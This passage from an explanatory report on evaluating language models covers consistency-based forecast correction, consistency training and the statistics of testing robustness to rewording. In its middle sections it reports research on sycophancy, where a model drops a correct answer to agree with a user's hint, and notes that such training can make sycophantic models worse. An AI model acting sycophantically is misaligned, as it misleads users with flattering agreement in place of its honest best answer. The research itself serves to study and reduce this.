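Paleka and colleagues tested more directly whether making forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate, using the trader's prices as new forecasts. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates related ones, gets a forecast for each from an ordinary model, and outputs the corrected probability for the original question. It can also apply the correction repeatedly.

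One correction does not make the forecasts fully consistent. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The system combines 0.5 and 0.6 into about 0.55 for the original question, and 0.6 and 0.7 into about 0.65 for the first paraphrase. The two answers still differ by about 0.1.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds of correction. The first five rows give average guaranteed profits, and lower is better throughout.

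| | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected-evidence check | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Conditional check | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
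| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each correction greatly improved consistency on the check it targeted. But correcting for negation more than doubled violations of the conditional check and worsened the Brier score. Correcting for paraphrases or expected evidence improved the Brier score somewhat. The team concludes that its corrections do not reliably improve the forecasts or their consistency on checks the corrections do not target.

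Forecasts on individual questions can get worse even though the trader's profit is guaranteed, because the guarantee covers the questions as a group. As with averaging over wordings, the combined probability can be less accurate than the better of the original answers. The original forecasts probably got worse because GPT-4o-mini was less accurate on the negated questions and those answers were averaged in.

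Overall consistency may still be useful, though. The negation correction improved consistency on one rule but raised the average violation across all ten from 0.030 to 0.046. The two corrections that lowered the average also lowered the Brier score. With only four variants of one model, this could be a coincidence, and averaging several forecasts often improves accuracy for reasons unrelated to logic. Still, the results suggest that evaluators should use many checks and keep some hidden from the developer.

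Testing more combinations would have been expensive. Applying all the checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini.

Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. The resulting model matched much larger ones in accuracy and calibration, and its long-term forecasts did much better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. One would expect this if consistency is partly a by-product of good forecasting, but it does not follow that training for consistency would produce good forecasts.

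### Training models to be consistent

Developers have nevertheless begun to train for consistency directly, mostly to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. A model may answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer if the user adds "I like answer A". In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question with such a hint the same way they had answered it without one. This method needs no answer key, and it avoids training a new model on the answers of an older, weaker model, which gave worse results in their comparison.

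"Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" tested two forms of consistency training on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the same output whether or not the prompt contains a hint, while activation consistency training teaches it to keep its internal activations the same. Both made the models more resistant to wrong hints without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Bias-augmented training slightly raised accuracy on two of the Gemma models.

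For questions with a misleading hint, greater consistency therefore meant greater accuracy. But consistency can't make the model more accurate than it is on the plain questions, because the model is copying its answers to those. If it gets 70% of the plain questions right, a perfectly consistent model also gets 70% right when hints are added, and it makes the same mistakes.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for using this approach much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it cannot detect contradictions between answers. They propose scoring groups of answers together, for example giving 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. The same method could cover paraphrases, logical implications, and whether a model correctly describes its own behaviour. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, makes a related proposal for probabilities,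 using the size of the best Dutch book as the training penalty.

A model could satisfy such a penalty uselessly, for instance by always answering 50% or by avoiding any definite statement. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend combining consistency with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. Andrews likewise treats the penalty as an addition to other training, since a model with perfectly coherent beliefs and preferences may still have terrible ones. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an adversary to look for checks the model is likely to fail, which would make it harder for the model to overfit to a fixed list.

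Critics could also say that the proposal only replaces one hard problem with another, since someone still has to decide which answers should agree. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising a contradiction is easier than writing a correct answer. This is true of a question and its negation, but less clear when a prompt includes the user's opinion, which is sometimes right.

### When the hint is right

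*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four training methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the methods come from Irpan and colleagues. The third matches the model's attention patterns with and without the hint, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the suggested answer. Earlier evaluations of these methods had used only wrong hints, but Gupta and colleagues also gave the models correct ones.

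All four methods reduced the effect of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The team measured how often a wrong hint changed a correct answer to a wrong one and how often a correct hint changed a wrong answer to a correct one. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the second rate fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the first. In the eighth, training hardly reduced the effect of wrong hints. A comparison on identical questions, with the hint placed before the answer options, gave a similar result.

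Whether training a model to ignore users' hints raises its accuracy depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without a hint, 90% with a correct hint and 40% with a wrong one. Training that makes it ignore all hints brings all three figures to 70%.

| Share of hints that are correct | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
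| 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 55% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 85% | 70% |

An evaluation that uses only wrong hints measures only the top row, so it does not show that the same training makes the model worse for users in the bottom row.

Even a bare statement such as "I believe the answer is B" is evidence for B if users are right more often than chance. Irpan and colleagues could reply that their method is meant for irrelevant cues, and that this statement is irrelevant because it contains no argument for B. The correct answer is indeed the same whatever the user believes, so a model that is already certain of the correct answer should ignore the hint. But the same rule can be wrong for probabilities, because when a model is uncertain, the best available probability for B depends on who suggested it.

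Pres and colleagues had already conceded that consistency training might make models too rigid, though they call how much an open empirical question. As a remedy, they propose adding ordinary rewards for correct answers, which the four methods do not do. Gupta and colleagues tried something similar by using the answer key to choose better training targets for the first method. Gemma then kept more of its response to correct hints but also resisted wrong ones less, so it had not learned to tell them apart. Qian Wang and colleagues had a more promising result. They made half the hints correct and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong. According to Gupta and colleagues, those models continued to perform well when the hint was right.

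Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question, and the training also carried over poorly to hints in other positions. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the two methods that match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Varying the position of the training hints made the activation-matching method work at the end too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the beginning.

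These experiments used small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may learn to distinguish hints better. Consistency training can also reinforce a model's existing faults, because the model supplies its own training targets. Both Gupta and colleagues and Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

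## How should an evaluation be designed so that its result carries over?

Consistent answers can still be wrong, so an evaluator who wants to measure accuracy needs problems with known answers. The evaluator must also decide in advance which other questions the result should apply to. That decision affects how to choose the wordings, how many problems to use and how to calculate the margin of error.

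### State the claim first

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions that the benchmark could have included. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the estimate depends on which questions were chosen. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

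A claim that covers rewording requires four decisions.

- Tasks: the evaluator specifies the problems and how often each kind comes up. Random friendship lists and lists from real schools are different tasks.
- Reformulations: the evaluator specifies which wordings count. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory, which asks how far a score carries over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. It describes the choice of acceptable prompts as a substantive decision, not a technical one.
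- Average or worst case: Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, recommend looking at the whole distribution of scores across prompts. The median represents typical performance, the 95th percentile what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile what an inexperienced user might get. A worst-case claim is stronger, since it says that the model is right whichever wording someone picks.
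- System: the claim is about either the model asked directly or a system that translates the problem first. DeepSeek-R1's 38% on inverted graph colouring, for example, says little about a system that restores the textbook version before consulting the model.

### Choose wordings by a procedure that others can repeat

A margin of error is meaningful only if the wordings come from a known sampling process, such as random draws from a list of 100 templates. Ten rewordings that an evaluator happened to think of do not qualify. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) goes further by treating the names and numbers in mathematics problems as parameters, so an evaluator can draw as many new problems as necessary from a defined distribution.

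A language model can write more varied paraphrases, but the result then applies to that model's style of paraphrasing. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on altered versions of popular benchmarks and found that GPT-4o's paraphrases hardly lowered most models' scores. They suggest that the models may be robust to paraphrases, or that GPT-4o may have standardised the language and made the questions easier. Testing on requests written by real users would help to distinguish these explanations.

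Only the wording should differ between variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all variants to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Otherwise a grading problem can look like sensitivity to wording.

### Check that the variants are equivalent

The safest method is to make the variants equivalent by construction. If a program inserts the same friendship list into two templates, and someone has checked that the templates express the same problem, the correct answers must match. If the rewording changes the list, as inversion does, a solver can compute both answers and compare them. Neither method is enough for free-form paraphrases, where the mistake may be in the text, so these also need judges, whose decisions people have to check.

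Romanou and colleagues accept a variant if it keeps the same correct answer and still contains everything needed to find it. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and alteration. Three experts also labelled 35 samples for each combination involving the riskiest alterations, such as typos and deleted words. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

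Chen and Besenk had crowd workers check an automatic filter. The workers found that 179 of the 189 variants it accepted (94.7%) had kept their original label, but so had 66 of the 108 it rejected. When the team deleted the most influential word from movie reviews, one model's answer changed in 17.57% of cases, and filtering reduced this to 1.71%. The true rate is probably in between, because the filter also removes valid variants.

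Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Hao and colleagues changed the mathematics of Putnam problems, they accepted a variant only after five o3 judges had approved it unanimously twice in a row. They calculate that a flawed variant has less than a one in 10 billion chance of passing if each judge errs at most 4% of the time. This assumes ten independent verdicts, but all five judges are the same model. If they all overlook the same flaws, up to 4% of flawed variants could pass. The team's manual audit of a tenth of the accepted variants is an important safeguard against this.

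Even a few faulty variants can distort a low failure rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 variants have a different correct answer from the original problem, and that the model fails on 2% of the valid ones, or about 20. If the model answers the faulty variants correctly as written, the old answer key marks all 20 of them wrong, so about half of the roughly 40 recorded failures are false alarms.

A random audit can estimate the share of faulty variants. If auditors find 4 faulty variants among 200, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. The auditors should not know which variants the model got wrong. If they check only the failures, they will remove the faulty variants that counted against the model and leave those that counted in its favour.

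### Count problems as well as questions

A model that fails one variant of a problem is more likely to fail the others. If each problem has m variants whose scores correlate at ρ, then n questions in total give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 200 problems, five variants each and a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 1,000/3.4, or 294, independent ones. The next table gives this effective sample size for other designs with the same correlation.

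| Problems | Variants of each | Questions asked | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 294 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 329 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 588 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 200 problems, the effective size cannot exceed 333, however many variants each problem has. At 80% accuracy, treating the 1,000 answers in the second row as independent gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 4.6.

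*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation without requiring its value in advance. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, and the 95% margin of error is about twice as large. Calculating a clustered standard error takes three steps.

1. Subtract the overall average from the score on each question.
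2. Add up these differences separately for each problem.
3. Square the totals, add the squares together, take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

Miller applied this method to real evaluations. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with a naive standard error of 0.86, so its 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements these methods for evaluation data.

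### Compare wordings on the same problems

To measure the effect of rewording, it is best to test the same problems in both wordings. Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 problems in the original wording and 148 of 200 after rewording, a loss of 6 points. If the two scores came from different sets of problems, the margin of error would be 8.2 points, and the loss could easily be due to chance. If the problems are the same, the evaluator can count how many answers changed in each direction. If 18 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the margin is only 4.7 points, so the loss is probably real.

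If each problem has several variants, the evaluator can average their scores and subtract the average from the score on the original. This leaves one difference per problem, which also accounts for the clustering of variants by problem.

Miller also gives a formula for choosing the number of questions. Under plausible assumptions, an evaluator needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. The formula also works for comparing two wordings. Many of the experiments in earlier sections used far fewer questions.

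### Separate rewording from chance

As with the renamed Putnam problems, one run per wording cannot separate the effect of rewording from chance. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording, its results on two wordings of a question will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), just as they would in two runs of the same prompt.

Romanou and colleagues report that prompt changes account for about half the variation in most open models' scores. They acknowledge that this figure is an upper bound on the effect of the changes, because they ran each prompt only once. Wording has no effect on the imaginary model above, but with enough variants their calculation would attribute nearly all the variation in its scores to wording.

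The evaluator has to repeat identical prompts to separate the two effects. Let p and q be the model's chances of answering a problem correctly under the first and second of two wordings.

1. One answer is right and the other wrong with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for the two different wordings.
2. For two runs of the same wording, the probability is 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).
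3. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves (p − q)².

If the results differ on 20% of the pairs with different wordings and on 14% of exact repeats, the average of (p − q)² is 0.06, where p and q are the model's chances of answering a problem correctly under two wordings. These chances therefore typically differ by about 24 percentage points.

Tasks with the same accuracy can differ in how consistent models' results are on individual questions. NIST describes a group of models that scored about 83% on both of two tasks, reading tables and checking logical arguments. Their results were less consistent for the logical arguments.

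Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 100%, which triples the variance between questions. Zheng and colleagues note that even at temperature zero, hardware and software can cause identical prompts to get different answers.

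Repeats improve the precision of an overall score only up to a point. In another of Miller's examples with evenly spread chances, asking each question twice lowers the variance by a third and asking four times lowers it by half, but no number of repeats can lower it by more than two thirds. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends repeating runs until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. Evaluators should aim for a set precision rather than a significant difference, because if they keep checking for significance, they will eventually find it by chance.

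### Use many prompt templates

Evaluators often put the same instructions around every problem. If this template happens to suit the model badly, the score will be too low however many problems the evaluator adds. Messing therefore splits the variance of an average score into separate sources. Leaving out differences between models and temperatures, the formula is

variance = A/N + B/V + C/(NV) + D/(NVR)

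for N problems, V templates and R runs of each prompt. A is the variance between problems and B the variance between templates. C comes from templates that suit some problems better than others, and D is run-to-run noise.

The table compares five ways to use 1,000 model calls. The values A = 0.096, B = 0.001, C = 0.03 and D = 0.033 are invented. In the last two rows, each template covers ten problems, so the formula's template term is B/100 and the last two terms are C/1,000 and D/1,000.

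| Design | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 200 problems, one template, five runs | 4.1 |
| 1,000 problems, one template | 3.4 |
| 200 problems, the same five templates for all | 2.7 |
| 200 problems, five of 100 templates for each | 2.4 |
| 1,000 problems, one of 100 templates for each | 1.3 |

With 1,000 problems and one template, the usual calculation gives a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the correct 3.4, because the data contain no information about other templates. Clustering by problem would not help. If the claim is about average accuracy, it is better to give each problem a different, randomly chosen template.

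The best design depends on the sizes of A, B, C and D, which Messing estimates from a small pilot. On the MMLU exam questions, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and templates for less than 3%, so adding questions was the first priority. Once all 200 available questions were in use, adding templates roughly halved the error compared with using only one. On a safety benchmark where language models judge the answers, the choice of judge mattered most. Using three templates and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%.

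Claims about unusually bad templates require a score for each template. Running 100 templates on all of MMLU would take about 1.4 million calls. Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, estimates the distribution of the 100 scores with about as many calls as it takes to run two templates.

1. It selects pairs of templates and questions at random, keeping the numbers balanced so that each template and each question comes up about equally often.
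2. It fits a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the template's quality minus the question's difficulty. For example, a template that is better by 0.5 raises a 50% chance to 62% and a 90% chance to 94%.
3. For each template, it combines the observed results with predictions for the remaining questions. The evaluator can then read off the median or any other percentile.

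The median can be estimated with few calls, but the extremes are harder, including the 5th percentile, which represents inexperienced users. The model also assumes that a template which is better for one question is better for all of them, so it cannot identify questions that are sensitive to a particular wording. The results apply only to the given set of templates, and the team does not settle how to choose that set. An overall average can also hide large effects. In the team's MMLU data, scores averaged over all 57 subjects varied little between templates, but within a subject the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points.

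### Scores that require every variant to be right

Some evaluations count a problem as solved only if the model gets every variant right. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each variant right, independently of the others, it will get all five variants of a problem right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and all ten only 35% of the time. A score of 59% on five variants would therefore not show that rewording causes any failures.

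The score also depends on whether the errors fall on the same problems, as coverage across several wordings does. At 90% accuracy, the score can be from 50% to 90%.

The right baseline for five reworded variants is five runs of the identical prompt. If a model passes all five identical runs on 70% of the problems and all five variants on 62%, rewording accounts for a loss of 8 percentage points. The other 30% would have failed without any rewording.

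### What a clean result supports

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 300 independently sampled reformulations, each of a different, randomly chosen problem. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But if the sample consists of five variants of each of 60 problems, and variants of a problem always fail together, it counts as only 60 independent tests and the upper limit rises to 4.9%. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure.

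This limit applies only to wordings from the same sampling process, not to wordings someone has chosen to cause a failure. Suppose one in 1,000 wordings of every problem makes the model fail. A test with 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding no failures, but a user who tries 3,000 random wordings of a single problem has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

A guided search can be faster. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, used evolutionary algorithms to find combinations of edits that cause many failures with little computation. Such a search also tends to pick out faulty variants, because a text that has lost its meaning often gets a different answer. One of their examples turns "Nothing - All good for purpose" into "Nohin! - All od fr purpe". To counter this, they multiply each combination's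 failure rate by a measure of how similar the edited text is to the original. A combination with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07, while one with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29.

A search disproves a worst-case claim if it finds a valid failure, but if it finds none, the evaluator can report only how hard the search was. To prove the claim, the evaluator can test every permitted wording, if the list is short, or use a system that provably translates them all into the same question.

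### Hold out whole types of reformulation

The table shows how much accuracy four models lost from different types of change in Romanou and colleagues' experiments. Each figure is the drop, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of that type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
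|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

An evaluator who tested Llama 3.1 8B only on paraphrases, however many, would find no loss in accuracy and would miss the drop of over 20 points caused by extra symbols. Combining changes can lower accuracy even more. Applying two changes to the same MMLU question reduced a small Qwen model's accuracy by up to about 45%.

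If the claim is meant to cover new kinds of rewording, the evaluator should keep at least one whole type out of development and use it only for the final test. Holding out individual paraphrases is not enough, because a model trained on other paraphrases from the same generator can overfit to that generator, much as a forecaster can overfit to one consistency check. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) suggests a natural way to divide the types. It replaces words with synonyms in one set of variants and changes only the sentence structure in another, for example from active to passive.

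A single held-out type is only one example of an unfamiliar rewording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the losses from the four types range from 0 to 21.6 points. If we treat these as random draws from a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for the loss from a fifth type runs from 0 to about 44 points. Testing more variants of the same four types would hardly narrow this interval.

### A plan for the teacher's question

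Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can be trusted to answer "Are three groups enough?" for 12 students. The results below are invented.

1. Claim: when teachers ask the model directly, its accuracy is at most 5 points lower than when it receives the same problems as graphs. This is an average over random friendship lists and over a stated set of wordings.
2. Problems: a program generates 1,000 friendship lists, and a solver finds the correct answers.
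3. Wordings: the evaluator writes 100 templates of three types, namely short notes, emails with irrelevant details, and tables. Another 20 templates imitate transcripts of speech, and the developer does not see these.
4. Equivalence: two people read every template. A program inserts the lists, and a second program extracts the friendships from each finished text and compares them with the original list.
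5. Pilot: the evaluator runs 50 problems twice in each of four templates and twice as graphs, to test the grading and estimate the variances. For each problem, the evaluator subtracts its average score in the teacher's wording from its average score as a graph. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.33.
6. Main test: the model answers each of the 1,000 problems twice as a graph and twice in one randomly assigned template. The expected margin of error is 1.96 × 0.33/√1,000, or about 2.0 points.
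7. Analysis: accuracy is 86% on the graphs and 83.5% in the teacher's wording. The loss is 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 4.5, which supports the claim. Results differ on 14% of exact repeats and 18% of pairs with different wordings, so the chance of a right answer typically differs by 20 points between the two wordings of a problem. A teacher with a single list should therefore not rely on the average.
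8. Held-out type: on 400 of the problems in the form of speech transcripts, the loss is 7 points, with a margin of about 3. The evaluator therefore limits the claim to written requests.
9. Translated system: in a separate test, the model only extracts the friendships from the 1,000 written requests, and a solver answers the question. The model gets 10 lists wrong, so this system is right at least 99% of the time in the test. The evaluator reports this as a result about the combined system, not about the model asked directly.
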